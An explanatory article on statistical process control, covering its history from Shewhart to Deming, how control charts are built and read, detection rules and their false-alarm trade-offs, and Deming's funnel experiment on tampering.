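# Statistical process control: detecting drift in processes that are poorly understood

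## What is a control chart, and what problem was it made to solve?

Statistical process control is a set of methods for using repeated measurements of an activity to judge whether the activity has changed. Its main tool is the control chart, a graph of the measurements in the order they were taken, with a horizontal line at their average and a limit line above and below it. The people in charge leave the activity alone while the points stay between the limits, and look for a cause when a point falls outside them. Walter Shewhart, a physicist in the American Bell telephone system, drew the first such chart in 1924 to help factory inspectors, and hospitals and other services later adopted it.

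A control chart only gives a signal, and people have to find the cause and fix it. For that reason, *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) prefers the name "statistical process monitoring", though "statistical process control" is still widely used.

### Which differences deserve a search?

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, starts from a manufacturer who makes millions of pencils, bars of soap or telephones a year. The manufacturer tries to make every piece meet a standard, but pieces keep failing to meet it. Shewhart's simplest illustration is handwriting. When a person tries to write the letter *a* the same way several times, the letters come out different because of the rough paper, the uneven pencil lead and many other causes that nobody could list. Yet one person's *a*'s vary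 only within a certain range, and they remain recognisably that person's.

Every process varies, even one that is running as well as it can, so variation alone is not evidence of trouble. The manufacturer needs to know which differences are worth investigating, and people are poor at judging that by eye.

Shewhart's inspection records for two kinds of apparatus show why a defect rate is hard to judge without knowing how many items were inspected. In May, 15 of the 498 type A items inspected were defective, or 3.01 percent. In February, 3 of 99 type B items were defective, or 3.03 percent. The yearly average for each type was about 1 percent. Because inspectors examined far fewer type B items, chance alone would make the type B percentage vary more from month to month. A manager reading the monthly figures would probably have worried equally about both types, though. Shewhart's upper limit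 for type A was 2.5 percent, and the same formula gives about 3.3 percent for type B. Type A exceeded its limit in two months and type B never did, so Shewhart recommended a search for causes only for type A. That search eventually found at least some of them.

### From the 1924 memorandum to Deming

According to *Shewhart, Walter Andrew* (Eisenhart, 2008), Western Electric, which made the Bell System's equipment, found around 1920 that repeatedly adjusting a process to cancel each departure from its average could make the output more variable. But a large departure, or a long run of departures in the same direction, might well need correcting. The company asked Shewhart to find out how to tell these situations apart.

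Shewhart proposed the first control chart in a one-page memorandum of 16 May 1924. The memorandum, which Hunter reproduces in *The First Control Chart*, opens with a colleague's recent remark that it was hard to design an inspection report that conveyed the most accurate information at a glance. Shewhart attached a chart to show whether variations in the percentage of defective apparatus were significant, conceded that the theory was "somewhat involved", and promised further memoranda. Wheeler (2024), in *A History of the Chart for Individual Values*, classes the chart as what is now called a p-chart, which plots the defective fraction in each period. Shewhart was working at Western Electric at the time. He later moved to Bell Telephone Laboratories, where some accounts place the invention, but the Laboratories were not formed until 1925.

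The new idea was to pay attention to the order of the measurements. Eisenhart points out that statisticians had been used to lumping measurements together and then calculating their average and spread. Ten loaves of bread that weigh between 790 and 810 grams have the same average and spread whatever order they left the oven in. But if each loaf was heavier than the one before, plotting the weights in order of baking shows the trend immediately.

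W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who did most to spread the control chart, met Shewhart in 1927, according to the Deming Institute's *Humble Beginnings & A Big Influence*. Shewhart's 1931 book inspired Deming, who arranged for him to give four lectures in Washington in 1938, according to Amstat News. Deming's help mattered because Shewhart's writing could be hard to follow. In a portrait carried by Amstat News (2009), Deming recalled that Shewhart wanted to make everything foolproof, and that he once told Shewhart a piece was now so foolproof that nobody would understand it. In 1950 Deming lectured on the method in Japan at the invitation of the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers, and Japanese manufacturers adopted it widely.

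Deming also changed the vocabulary. Shewhart had called the many unknown causes of a process's ordinary variation "chance causes", and the causes that an investigator can find and remove "assignable causes". In *Some Statistical Logic in the Management of Quality* (1971), Deming instead used the terms "common causes", for those that affect all the workers in a system, and "special causes", for those that affect a particular worker or machine.

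The change of names mattered because "chance causes" suggests variation that one should leave to chance. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, thought this the right attitude for a worker whose process is stable, but quite wrong for management, which could buy better materials, improve the lighting or redesign the product. Deming's impression from a consulting career was that the system accounted for about 85 percent of trouble and special causes for about 15 percent, but Deming offered these figures only as a rough indication.

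### The basic terms, in a bakery

Suppose a small bakery bakes 800-gram loaves every day. Baking them is a process, meaning a repeated activity whose output can be measured over time. The loaves differ by a few grams because the flour is damper on some days, the baker's hand is not perfectly steady and the oven runs hotter at the back. These causes are always present, and the variation they produce is called common-cause variation. One morning an assistant misreads the recipe, and the loaves come out far too light. The misreading is a special cause, meaning a cause from outside the usual system that changes the output.

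Sigma is the standard deviation of the quantity on the chart, roughly how far a typical point lies from the average. Practitioners estimate it from short-term variation so that slow changes in the process do not inflate it. Control limits usually lie three sigma either side of the average, so if the bakery's loaves average 800 grams and sigma is 5 grams, the limits are 785 and 815 grams. The bakery calculates these limits from its past loaves, so they do not depend on specification limits, which come from outside requirements such as a customer's minimum weight. One customer may accept anything above 780 grams while another insists on 795, but the control limits stay the same.

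A process is in statistical control when it shows only common-cause variation. Shewhart defined control as the ability to predict from past experience, at least within limits, how something will vary in future. A baker whose process is in control can promise a customer that nearly all of tomorrow's loaves will weigh between 785 and 815 grams. A stable process can still give unsatisfactory results. In one of Deming's examples, 20 workers doing essentially the same job formed a stable process that steadily produced 2 percent defective items. Deming held that statistical control is not the natural state of a manufacturing process, and that a factory reaches it only by removing special causes one by one.

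A control chart is used in two stages, which *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes in their modern form. In the baseline period, say January, the baker weighs loaves and computes the limits from their weights. In the monitoring period, from February on, the baker compares the weight of each new loaf with those limits. A fault present throughout January would be built into the limits, so it would look normal in February.

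Sometimes a point falls outside the limits even though the process has not changed. This is a false alarm, and a loaf of 816 grams on an ordinary morning is an example. If the weights follow a bell curve, about three loaves in a thousand cause a false alarm.

Real changes may be sudden or gradual. If the baker buys a new scale on Monday that reads 10 grams too high, every loaf from Monday onward is about 10 grams light. A sudden change that lasts, like this one, is called a shift. If the spring of the old scale weakens over a year, the weight of the loaves drifts, which means it changes gradually rather than on any one day.

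Stationarity means that the statistical behaviour of a process stays the same over time. The bakery's process is stationary if a loaf from March is as likely to weigh 805 grams as a loaf from January. A growing child's height, measured every birthday, is not stationary. Autocorrelation means that each measurement depends on the ones before it. Outdoor temperature is autocorrelated, since a warm day tends to follow a warm day. In the bakery, a batch of wet dough may produce a dozen heavy loaves in a row. Neighbouring loaves then resemble one another, so sigma, which is calculated from short-term variation, is too small and the limits are too narrow.

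### The two opposite mistakes

A person watching a process can mistake noise for a signal, or a signal for noise. Deming describes these mistakes in terms of a machine operator, who can adjust the machine when it would have been better to leave it alone, or leave it alone when it needs adjusting.

It is less obvious why the first mistake should make the output worse, and not merely waste time. Imagine that the baker's process is stable and correctly centred, and call the random error of each loaf e, with variance σ². Left alone, each loaf misses 800 grams by its own e. Now suppose the baker corrects after every loaf, moving the portion setting by the full amount of the last miss in the opposite direction. The setting now always carries the previous loaf's accident in reverse, so each loaf misses by

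e(this loaf) − e(previous loaf).

The two errors are independent, so their variances add to 2σ², and the standard deviation rises by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent. By responding to every loaf, the baker has made the bread less uniform. Western Electric had run into this effect, and Eisenhart notes that Preston Hammer published a mathematical explanation of it in 1950. NHS Education for Scotland's *Understanding variation*, which teaches the method to health service staff, calls this mistake "tampering".

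The second mistake lets the trouble continue, so the assistant keeps misreading the recipe and the shop keeps selling light loaves.

No setting of the limits removes both risks. Shewhart described the trade-off in terms of P, the probability that a point from an unchanged process falls inside the limits. N samples from such a process will lead to (1 − P)N needless searches for trouble on average, or three in a thousand samples when P is 0.997. Wider limits raise P and prevent some of those searches, but they also miss more real changes. Some value of P minimizes the total cost, but Shewhart did not claim to be able to calculate it, and he thought it probably differed from one quality characteristic to another. Three sigma was the value that experience had shown to be acceptable. That compromise suited the costs of factory work, and a process in which a missed change is ruinous, or a search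 is very expensive, might reasonably call for a different one.

Deming applied the idea of the first mistake to people as well as machines. He asked a manager at a motor-freight company how much of its shortage and damage, 7,911 cases at one terminal in 1974, was the drivers' fault. The manager replied, "All of it," which Deming took as a guarantee that the losses would continue, because nobody would look at the system the drivers worked in.

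Another case concerned a skilled worker who stencilled figures onto instrument dials. The plant manager pointed out, correctly, that every dial this worker spoiled could have been a good one. But the weekly counts of spoiled dials were in statistical control, and Deming concluded that the worker could not do better without a completely new start. That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the chart supports. A stable record is good evidence that no particular week had a cause of its own worth looking for. One would have to try a change, such as a different way of holding the stencil, to find out whether the worker could improve.

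### A line that can move

The statistician William Woodall has argued that the distinction between common and special causes depends on context, and that the same cause may be common at one time and special at another.

Humidity is a good example. Deming lists it among the common causes, along with poor light and vibration, because it affects everyone in the plant and no single worker can control it. Suppose management installs air-conditioning and somebody recomputes the control limits from the steadier output. A humid afternoon now occurs only when the equipment breaks down, so its effect on the product stands out as a special cause, even though the physics of damp air hasn't changed.

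The line also depends on which measurements are compared. Shewhart tested samples of one alloy from five companies, whose average tensile strengths ran from 24,660 to 34,332 pounds per square inch. Three of the five averages fell outside the control limits, so the difference between suppliers seemed worth investigating. But if a factory mixes metal from all five suppliers, that difference becomes a permanent part of its process, and Deming lists "mixing product from streams of production" as a common cause. Similarly, if the baker estimates sigma from loaves of a single dough, the differences between doughs will show up as signals. Estimating it from many doughs produces wider limits, and the same differences fall inside them.

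Woodall's point makes it hard to accept Deming's claim that simple charts can eliminate confusion between the two kinds of cause "with almost unerring accuracy". A chart compares new points with one baseline under one way of sampling, and changing either can reverse the result even when the process stays the same. This favours Shewhart's more modest view that expecting such rules to be infallible is too much, and that it is enough if they work in the majority of cases.

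## How is a control chart built and read?

The arithmetic behind a control chart takes a few minutes, but deciding what to measure and which measurements to compare is harder.

### Charting a school bus

The textbook chapter *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* (Phase I is the baseline period) includes an example small enough to follow in full. Eleven-year-old Patrick Nolan chose to study the lateness of his school bus for a science project.

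Patrick first chose to record how many minutes after eight o'clock the bus arrived. The quantity must keep the same meaning throughout. If he had sometimes noted when the bus came into view and sometimes when its doors opened, the chart would have mixed changes in the bus's arrival with changes in how he timed it.

Patrick then timed the bus on 26 mornings to set the baseline, and wrote down anything unusual about each one. The chapter's general advice is to collect at least 25 points.

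The third step is to estimate the short-term variation. The simplest way is to take the difference between each measurement and the one before it, ignoring whether the value went up or down. These differences are called moving ranges. Patrick's 26 mornings give 25 moving ranges, which average 3.18 minutes.

The limits lie 2.66 times that distance on either side of the mean, for a reason explained below. The bus arrived 18.9 minutes past eight on average, so the limits are 18.9 ± 8.5, or 10.4 and 27.4 minutes past eight.

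Two mornings fall outside the limits, at 28 and 27.5 minutes past the hour. Patrick's notes show that the door opener was broken on one of those days and that the bus had a new driver on the other. On a third morning the bus came at 22 minutes past, well inside the limits. Traffic, weather and slow boarding at earlier stops are enough to explain that time.

The sixth step is to drop any point whose cause investigators have found and can prevent from recurring, since it widens the limits, and then recalculate the mean and limits. Without the two late mornings, the mean falls to 18.2 minutes and the limits become roughly 12 and 24.5. A bus at 26 minutes past now counts as a signal, though it would have been inside the first limits. The other 24 mornings all lie inside the new limits, so the baseline is finished.

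During the monitoring period, the limits stay fixed and each new morning's result goes on the chart as it comes in. The chapter also recommends keeping a list of the causes found so far and their remedies, so that whoever sees the next signal knows where to look first.

Sometimes nobody can find a cause. In another case from the chapter, a factory measured the electrical resistance of coils in 25 groups of five. One group varied too widely, and the staff traced this to a new supplier. The averages of three more groups fell outside the limits. An oven had been too hot for one and a worker had used the wrong die for another, but no one could explain the third. The chapter proposes deleting the unexplained group along with the three explained ones, although in a later example it keeps an unexplained point.

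When no cause can be found for a point outside the limits, leaving it in the calculation seems safer. Deleting it means assuming that the unknown cause will not come back. Deleting it also narrows the limits, bringing them closer to the next most extreme point. And there may have been no special cause, since even a stable process with normally distributed output has about a 6 or 7 percent chance of putting at least one of 25 points beyond three sigma.

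### Where 2.66 comes from

Patrick's chart is an individuals chart, meaning one that plots single measurements and not averages of several. Suppose a pharmacy checks a dispensing pump once a day. The doses average 50 millilitres and the average moving range is 2.0, so the limits are

50 ± 2.66 × 2.0 = 50 ± 5.32, or 44.68 and 55.32 millilitres.

The constant converts an average moving range into three sigma. If the measurements are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 × σ. This is the same adding of variances that made the baker's corrections harmful. For a bell curve centred on zero, the average size of a value, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. Putting the two together,

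average moving range = √2 × √(2/π) × σ = 1.128σ.

Sigma is therefore the average moving range divided by 1.128. For the pump, sigma is 1.77 millilitres. Three sigma is 3/1.128, or 2.66, times the average moving range. The conversion gives the wrong sigma if neighbouring measurements resemble each other, a problem covered in a later section.

### Why not use the ordinary standard deviation?

Any spreadsheet will compute the standard deviation of a whole column of numbers at once, and it is tempting to use that for sigma. But suppose the pump slips out of adjustment after the ninth day of a twelve-day record:

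50, 51, 49, 50, 51, 49, 50, 51, 49, 58, 59, 58.

The table shows the limits that each method gives for this record, and for Patrick's bus before he removed the two late mornings.

| Data | How sigma is estimated | Sigma | Limits | Points outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump (ml) | Moving ranges | 1.77 | 46.8 to 57.4 | 3 |
| Pump (ml) | All readings at once | 3.85 | 40.5 to 63.6 | 0 |
| Bus (minutes) | Moving ranges | 2.82 | 10.4 to 27.4 | 2 |
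| Bus (minutes) | All readings at once | 3.36 | 8.8 to 29.0 | 0 |

If sigma is calculated from all the readings at once, both charts look stable. The pump's shift affects only one of the eleven moving ranges, the jump of 9 between the ninth and tenth days. But it also raises the overall mean, leaving the early readings below it and the late ones far above it, which inflates nearly every deviation used in the ordinary standard deviation. The limits become so wide that the shifted readings fall inside them. Woodall and the software developer Annie Dudley give the same warning in JMP's *On 100 years of the Shewhart control chart*, and recommend using the variation within samples.

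### Rational subgroups

A factory that makes thousands of items a day can measure several at a time. The coil factory measured five at a time, plotting their average on one chart and their range (the largest value minus the smallest) on another. The average range replaces the average moving range in calculating the limits. For groups of five, the limits for the averages are the overall mean ± 0.577 times the average range, with the factor taken from standard tables. After the staff removed the three groups with known causes, this gave limits of 18.98 and 22.75 ohms.

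These limits make sense only if the differences within a group come from common causes alone. A group chosen to meet this condition is called a rational subgroup. Wheeler (2015), in *Rational Subgrouping*, recommends choosing each group from a small region of time, space or product, so that conditions within it are similar.

Open Oregon, a publisher of free textbooks, gives the example of a bottling line. If an inspector takes four consecutive bottles every 20 minutes, the bottles in each group were filled under nearly identical conditions. If something disturbs the line between visits, the group averages will differ by more than the bottles within a group do. If the inspector instead picks each group of four at random from the whole day's bottles, any disturbance will add to the variation within groups, which widens the control limits.

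A control chart can look more stable than it should when its samples are grouped badly. Suppose four machines fill bottles to slightly different levels and every group contains one bottle from each. The range within each group is then large, which makes the control limits wide, while the group averages stay close to the centre line. Western Electric's *Statistical Quality Control Handbook* (1956) calls this pattern stratification and treats 15 consecutive points within one sigma of the centre line as evidence of it. In a properly sampled stable process, only about three in every thousand sets of 15 consecutive points would all fall that close.

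Subgroups can also capture too little of a process's ordinary variation. *The Forgotten Art of Rational Subgrouping*, a chapter of an online textbook for health services, gives the example of a person who weighs themselves three times every morning and computes limits from the differences between the three readings. Those differences are tiny, so the limits are narrow and ordinary day-to-day changes in weight set off repeated false alarms. The remedy is to average each day's three readings and plot the averages on an individuals chart.

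The same chapter plots hospital infections with the bacterium *C. difficile* by month and then by two-month period. The monthly chart shows a single extreme value and a lasting shift, and both signals disappear when the months are combined. Recording data by month keeps both charts possible, because a two-month total can't be split back into months.

The chapter notes that this is circular, because people need rational subgroups to understand a process but must already understand it somewhat to form them. Someone charting a bottling line has to know enough about it to tell roughly when conditions are alike, even if they don't know why a valve sticks.

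### Charting a proportion

Many processes produce only passes and failures. They call for a p-chart, the type that Shewhart drew in 1924. If p is the average fraction that fail and n the number of items inspected in each period, the limits are

p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose a plant inspects 400 items a day and finds 5 percent of them defective on average. The binomial standard deviation of the daily proportion is √(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 0.0109. The control limits are three standard deviations, or 0.0327, either side of the average, at about 1.7 and 8.3 percent. An average day therefore has 20 defective items, and the staff look for a cause when they find 34 or more, or 6 or fewer.

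This calculation does not use a moving range because, if every item has the same chance of being defective and the items are independent, the average alone determines how much the daily fraction should vary. If either condition fails, the limits will be wrong, however much data the plant collects.

Smaller samples need wider limits, as with Shewhart's type B apparatus. With 100 items a day instead of 400, the upper limit rises to 11.5 percent. The calculated lower limit is below zero, so practitioners set it at zero, and the chart cannot signal an unusually good day. If the number of items changes from day to day, the limits must change too.

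A signal on a p-chart may mean that the product has changed or, as Western Electric pointed out, that the inspectors have changed what they count as defective.

Pass-or-fail data also reveal less about causes than measurements do. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I* describes a plant that made cardboard cans for frozen orange juice and inspected 50 cans every half hour. Two of the first 30 samples fell above the upper limit. To find out why, the staff sorted the defective cans by type of fault. More than 65 percent were sealing or adhesive failures. Operators usually cause such faults, and one of the two samples came from a half hour when a temporary, inexperienced worker was running the machine. The other coincided with a new batch of cardboard.

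The staff removed both samples and recomputed the limits. The process now looked stable, apart from one sample just above the new limit, which they left in, but 21.5 percent of the cans were defective. There was no particular half hour left to investigate, so engineers had to study the whole process, and they adjusted the machine. The next 24 samples ran mostly below the old centre line. Since the staff knew the adjustment had caused the drop, they computed new limits from those samples, and 40 further samples stayed within them. The defect rate was now about 11 percent, which was still too high for the plant.

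### The Western Electric rules

A single point beyond three sigma is a good sign of a large change. A smaller change may leave every point inside the limits but produce an unlikely pattern, such as eight points in a row above the centre line. Western Electric taught its staff four tests and told them to practise until they could apply the tests at a glance. All the points that count towards a test must lie on the same side of the centre line. The last column gives the chance that a given stretch of points from a stable, normally distributed process will meet the test on one particular side.

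| Rule | Signal | Chance per side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One point beyond three sigma | 0.13% |
| 2 | Two of three successive points beyond two sigma | 0.15% |
| 3 | Four of five successive points beyond one sigma | 0.28% |
| 4 | Eight successive points on one side of the centre line | 0.39% |

The patterns look very different, but all of them are rare to a similar degree.

A worked example in the handbook shows how the extra rules can catch a signal that Rule 1 misses. It charts 15 months of earnings figures for a group of workers, with a mean of 30.7 and limits of 20.6 and 40.8. The last two figures are 40.1 and 40.6, just inside the upper limit, so Rule 1 gives no signal. But both are above the two-sigma line, which is at about 37.4, and two successive points beyond that line meet Rule 2, so someone should investigate what happened in those two months.

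Users mark only the point that completes a pattern. The cause has usually been present for longer, so after eight points on one side of the center line, an investigator should look back at least to the first of the eight.

The extra rules cause more false alarms. With Rule 1 alone, the bakery's chart gives about 2.7 false alarms per thousand points, or one every 370 points on average. With all four rules, the average interval drops to 91.75 points, according to *Shewhart control chart rules*, part of the documentation for the statistics program Analyse-it. *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules* (1987) showed how to calculate such intervals exactly using Markov chains, models in which the chances at each step depend only on the present state.

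For one chart with one point a day, this means a false alarm every three months instead of every year, which most people could tolerate. A plant that keeps a hundred such charts would go from one false alarm every three or four days to slightly more than one a day, and its staff might well stop investigating them properly. Western Electric acknowledged in a footnote to its handbook that the combined tests find real causes sooner but also mark more points when nothing is wrong.

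Analyse-it advises users to choose their rules before they look at the chart, and considers most of the extra rules suitable only while a process is being brought under control. For later monitoring, it generally prefers Rule 1 together with a CUSUM or EWMA chart, which accumulates small deviations over many points.

*Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, an appendix to the same online textbook for health services, keeps Rule 1 and adds two tests that adapt to the length of the record. One detects an unusually long run on one side of the centre line, and the other detects unusually few crossings of it. In 2,000 simulated 24-point charts, the added tests signalled in 7 percent of the stable charts and in 89 percent of those whose average shifted by two standard deviations halfway through. These rates are per chart, so they can't be compared directly with an interval of 92 points.

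### Why the trend rule performs badly

Another popular rule gives a signal when several points in a row all rise or all fall. It isn't one of the four Western Electric tests, although the handbook mentions such sequences as a possible sign of a trend. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* finds that six points is the most common requirement, while some authors use five or seven. SAS's *Interpreting Standard Tests for Special Causes* repeats the 1985 advice of the statistician Lloyd Nelson, who recommended the rule for routine use and listed tool wear and exhausted chemical baths among the causes it might reveal.

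When a process drifts steadily upward, the points on its chart usually don't rise steadily, because the random error in each point is much larger than the drift from one point to the next.

If the average rises by 0.3 sigma with every point, the process moves three sigma in ten points, which is a fast drift. But the rise per point is small compared with the difference between two neighbouring random errors, which has a standard deviation of 1.41 sigma. Each point therefore has only about a 58 percent chance of being higher than the one before, and a single lower point restarts the count of consecutive rises. An unusually high point also tends to be followed by a lower one, which makes long climbs even rarer.

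Rules based on the centre line avoid this weakness because the drift adds up. Once the average has risen by three sigma, nearly every point lies above the line, even though neighbouring points still jump up and down.

In *Run Charts Revisited*, Anhøj and Olesen (2014) compared the trend rule with the tests for long runs and few crossings by simulating 1,000 charts of each length from 2 to 100 points. With a drift of 0.3 standard deviations per point, the trend rule signaled in only about 20 percent of the 100-point charts, although the average had moved almost 30 standard deviations by the end. The tests for long runs and few crossings detected the same drift almost every time within 20 points.

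Anhøj and Olesen used a version of the trend rule that required a longer climb on longer charts, to limit false alarms. A fixed six-point rule would signal more often on long charts, including stable ones. Anhøj and Olesen called the trend rule "virtually useless" for detecting steady drift and recommended that people stop using it.

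## How can a chart detect a change whose cause nobody knows?

Patrick Nolan could see from 26 arrival times that his bus was unusually late on two mornings, without needing to understand engines or traffic. Shewhart's theory of control explains why, and under what conditions, a record of past output can be enough to detect a change.

### Prediction without a mechanism

Nobody can predict a particular person's lifespan or the breaking strength of a particular steel wire the way astronomers can predict the minute of an eclipse from the laws of motion. Shewhart therefore asked only for prediction within limits, which means being able to state, at least approximately, the probability that the next observation will fall in a given range.

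Whether this is possible depends on the causes at work. Shewhart asked his readers what their favourite stock would cost in thirty years, and what proportion of heads they would expect from a hundred tosses of a penny thirty years from now. Nobody can trace the causes in either case, yet most people would bet on the coin and not on the stock. His first postulate is therefore that only some systems of unknown causes let us predict the future from the past.

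He then postulated that constant systems of chance causes exist in nature, meaning systems in which the probability of each result does not change with time. One of his examples was death rates. No one can say who will die next year or of what, but the death rate at a given age changes little in a large and fairly uniform population. Another was Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid. The physicist Perrin recorded a particle's position at equal intervals and found that it moved in completely irregular directions. Yet the sizes of such moves follow a bell curve, and particles in liquid trapped inside quartz for thousands of years still move in the same way.

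Shewhart thought that most production processes contain some causes that come and go. His third postulate is that people can find and remove these assignable causes. Removing them leaves a constant system, which the manufacturer can predict without understanding it.

This matters most where testing destroys the product. The only way to learn how long a fuse takes to blow is to blow it, so a manufacturer can never test the fuses it sells. Shewhart (1939), in *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, describes a fuse-making process from which engineers had removed the assignable causes. The averages of 136 successive samples stayed within the control limits almost as well as numbers drawn at random from a bowl. A customer has some reason to trust the untested fuses from such a process.

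If the causes of variation have stayed the same, nearly every point will fall inside the limits. A point outside them means that either a rare accident has happened or the causes have changed. This reasoning requires no knowledge of flour or ovens, because the limits come from past measurements.

The probability that a signal is real also depends on how often the process changes. Suppose a change affects one point in a hundred and the chart catches half of these. Among 10,000 points there will be about 50 true signals and 27 false alarms, so roughly two signals in three are real. If changes are ten times rarer, there will be only about 5 true signals and still about 27 false alarms. Shewhart's experience fits this pattern. Early in the work on a process, people who looked for a cause after a signal almost always found one. After they had removed most of the causes, signals became rare and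 the searches usually found nothing.

### The economic case for three sigma

Shewhart saw several obstacles to calculating the limits with the lowest total cost. The calculation requires the full distribution of the plotted quantity, which a manufacturer seldom knows. The best limits might not be equally far from the average. And a company that makes thousands of different parts needs one rule that works for nearly all of them.

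He settled on limits at equal distances and looked for a multiple of sigma that worked. A theorem of the Russian mathematician Chebyshev gave him some protection against odd distributions. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the proportion of values within *t* standard deviations of the mean is at least

1 − 1/t².

For t = 3 this is 8/9, or about 89 percent, compared with 99.7 percent for a bell curve. Theory therefore gives only weak support to the three sigma that experience had suggested. (Statisticians still dispute whether the limits are probability statements at all, which a later section takes up.)

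Shewhart later added that exact probabilities would be of little use in the early stages. They give the chance of searching for a cause when there is none, which matters less at that point than the chance of catching a real one. They also rest on assumptions that don't hold until the process is in control. He defined an assignable cause as one that an experiment can find without costing more than the discovery is worth. A fault could therefore stop being assignable if the search for it became more expensive.

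A rule of this kind has to be justified by how well it works in practice. Shewhart wrote that a "fine ancestry of highbrow statistical theorems" could not justify it, and offered evidence from a large trial in the telephone system. The trial covered about thirty items that the company made in lots running into millions a year. In 1923–24 he rated them 68 percent in control, with an average of 1.4 percent defective. By late 1926, after engineers had traced and removed causes behind the points outside the limits, the figures were 84 percent and 0.8 percent. The improvement is large, but the trial had no comparison group, and the engineers may well have improved the products in other ways over those years.

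Shewhart noticed a different weakness. The trial showed that people could find causes when points fell outside the limits, but not that they would fail to when points fell inside.

Researchers looking for a cheaper electrical insulation material carefully eliminated every cause of variation they knew of, then measured the resistance of 204 samples. When they plotted the averages of groups of four, several fell outside the control limits. They searched again and found several more causes. After they removed these, every average in a new series fell within the limits. Because the project was important, they kept looking for causes but found no more.

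This is a single case, and an unsuccessful search does not prove there was nothing to find. The first half of the story is better evidence, because specialists had dealt with everything they could think of, and a chart that used none of their knowledge of materials still showed they had missed something.

### What people still have to know

The researchers did have to choose to measure resistance. Shewhart held that even the simplest object has more characteristics than anyone can list, and that a manufacturer measures only a few. For a relay, an electrically operated switch, he suggested capacity, inductance and resistance. If only inductance changes, a chart of resistance will not detect the change.

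They also had to know how to measure it. If the baker weighs both the dough and the finished loaves on the faulty new scale, the scale adds the missing 10 grams back to each loaf's reading, and the chart shows no change.

The chart also depends on how the measurements are grouped. Shewhart wrote the 204 insulation measurements on chips, mixed them in a bowl and drew them out one at a time. The average and spread were unchanged, but when he charted the measurements in the new order, no point fell outside the limits. A plant that tips its parts into a tray before inspecting them also loses the order in which they were made.

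Larger groups can hide a cause too. With the measurements in their original order, four groups of 51 still gave a signal, but two groups of 102 did not. Small groups also make the search easier, because investigators need only ask what was happening while four pieces were being made. But somebody still has to judge when conditions were alike, as on the bottling line. Shewhart thought these judgements were essential, though he did not rely on them alone. In his experience, when scientists and engineers believed they had taken a set of measurements under the same conditions, the set almost always failed the chart's test.

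Finally, a sound baseline needs enough measurements. The first eight insulation measurements gave no signal, even though the process was not in control. Shewhart reported that he had never seen a conclusion of control hold up when it was based only on so small a sample. He wanted at least 25 successive groups of four without a signal, and at least 1,000 measurements if a company planned to set the narrowest economical tolerances.

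A signal still shows only roughly when something changed. Patrick's two late mornings look almost identical on his chart, and he needed his notes to tell which was caused by the broken door opener and which by the new driver.

### The funnel experiment

Someone who does not know the cause of a bad result may be tempted to adjust the process to compensate for it. Deming used an experiment with a funnel to show what such adjustments do to a stable process. The experimenter aims the funnel at a target on a sheet of paper, drops a marble through it and marks where the marble comes to rest. The marble rarely stops exactly on the target, so the experimenter must decide whether to move the funnel before the next drop.

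Georgantzas and Orsini point out in *Tampering Dynamics* that Deming credited the experiment to Lloyd Nelson, the statistician who recommended the trend rule. But the Deming Institute describes the experiment as Deming's own.

To see what each way of moving the funnel does, take distances along one line through the target. Let f(k) be the position of the funnel on drop k and e(k) the random error of that drop. The marble stops at

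y(k) = f(k) + e(k).

The errors are independent, with variance σ². Rule 1 is to leave the funnel alone, so f is always zero and the variance of the results is σ².

Under Rule 2, the experimenter moves the funnel from its present position by the amount of the last miss, in the opposite direction:

f(k+1) = f(k) − y(k) = −e(k), so y(k+1) = e(k+1) − e(k).

The variance doubles and the standard deviation rises by 41 percent, as with the baker's corrections to the portion setting. Georgantzas and Orsini compare this rule to a conference room where each person who enters feels too hot or too cold and resets the thermostat.

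Rule 3 sounds almost the same, but the experimenter measures the correction from the target and not from where the funnel now stands. Suppose the funnel is 4 units left of the target and the marble drops straight down. Rule 2 brings the funnel back to the target, while Rule 3 sends it 4 units to the right. In symbols, f(k+1) = −y(k), and therefore

y(k+1) = e(k+1) − y(k) = e(k+1) − e(k) + e(k−1) − …

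and so on back to the first drop. No past error ever fades out of this sum. By drop k it contains k independent errors, so the variance is kσ² and keeps growing. The alternating signs make the marble swing from one side to the other, as in a price war where each shop overreacts to the other's last move.

Under Rule 4, the experimenter gives up on the target and sets the funnel over the place where the last marble stopped. Then

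y(k+1) = y(k) + e(k+1),

which is the sum of all the errors so far. The variance is again kσ², but the marble now wanders away gradually. Mathematicians call this a random walk. After 100 drops the standard deviation is ten times what it would have been if nobody had touched the funnel. Olsen (2007), in *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited*, gives the case of an operator who matches the colour of each piece to the piece before it. Companies do something similar when each new employee learns the job from the previous one.

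Reshef's *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* works through 15 drops using the same random errors for every rule, so only the adjustments differ.

| Rule | Where the funnel goes next | Variance at drop k | Largest miss in Reshef's 15 drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays over the target | σ² | 5 |
| 2 | Moves from its present position to cancel the last miss | 2σ² (from the second drop) | 10 |
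| 3 | Goes as far from the target as the last miss, on the other side | kσ² | 16 |
| 4 | Goes to where the last marble stopped | kσ² | 7 |

Under Rule 2, the sixth drop missed by 10 because the experimenter had corrected for the random error in the fifth. That error was +5, so the correction was −5, which added to the sixth drop's own random error of −5.

Rule 4 looks mild in such a short run, and it can look milder still to someone who doesn't measure from the target. *The Funnel Experiment* (Singer and Ben-Gal, 2007) cites an analysis that found Rule 3's results about three times as spread out as Rule 4's. Measured from the target, the two have the same variance at every drop. But Rule 4's marbles follow a random walk and tend to stray together, so they stay closer to their own average, and over a long run their variance around that average is about a third of Rule 3's. An operator who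 checks only that each piece resembles its neighbours will see much less of the problem.

### When adjustment helps

The case against adjusting depends on the errors being independent. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, objected that independent errors are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had given excellent results for decades. In a chemical plant that draws its raw material from a large tank, for example, the concentration now is close to what it was a minute ago, so one error helps to predict the next.

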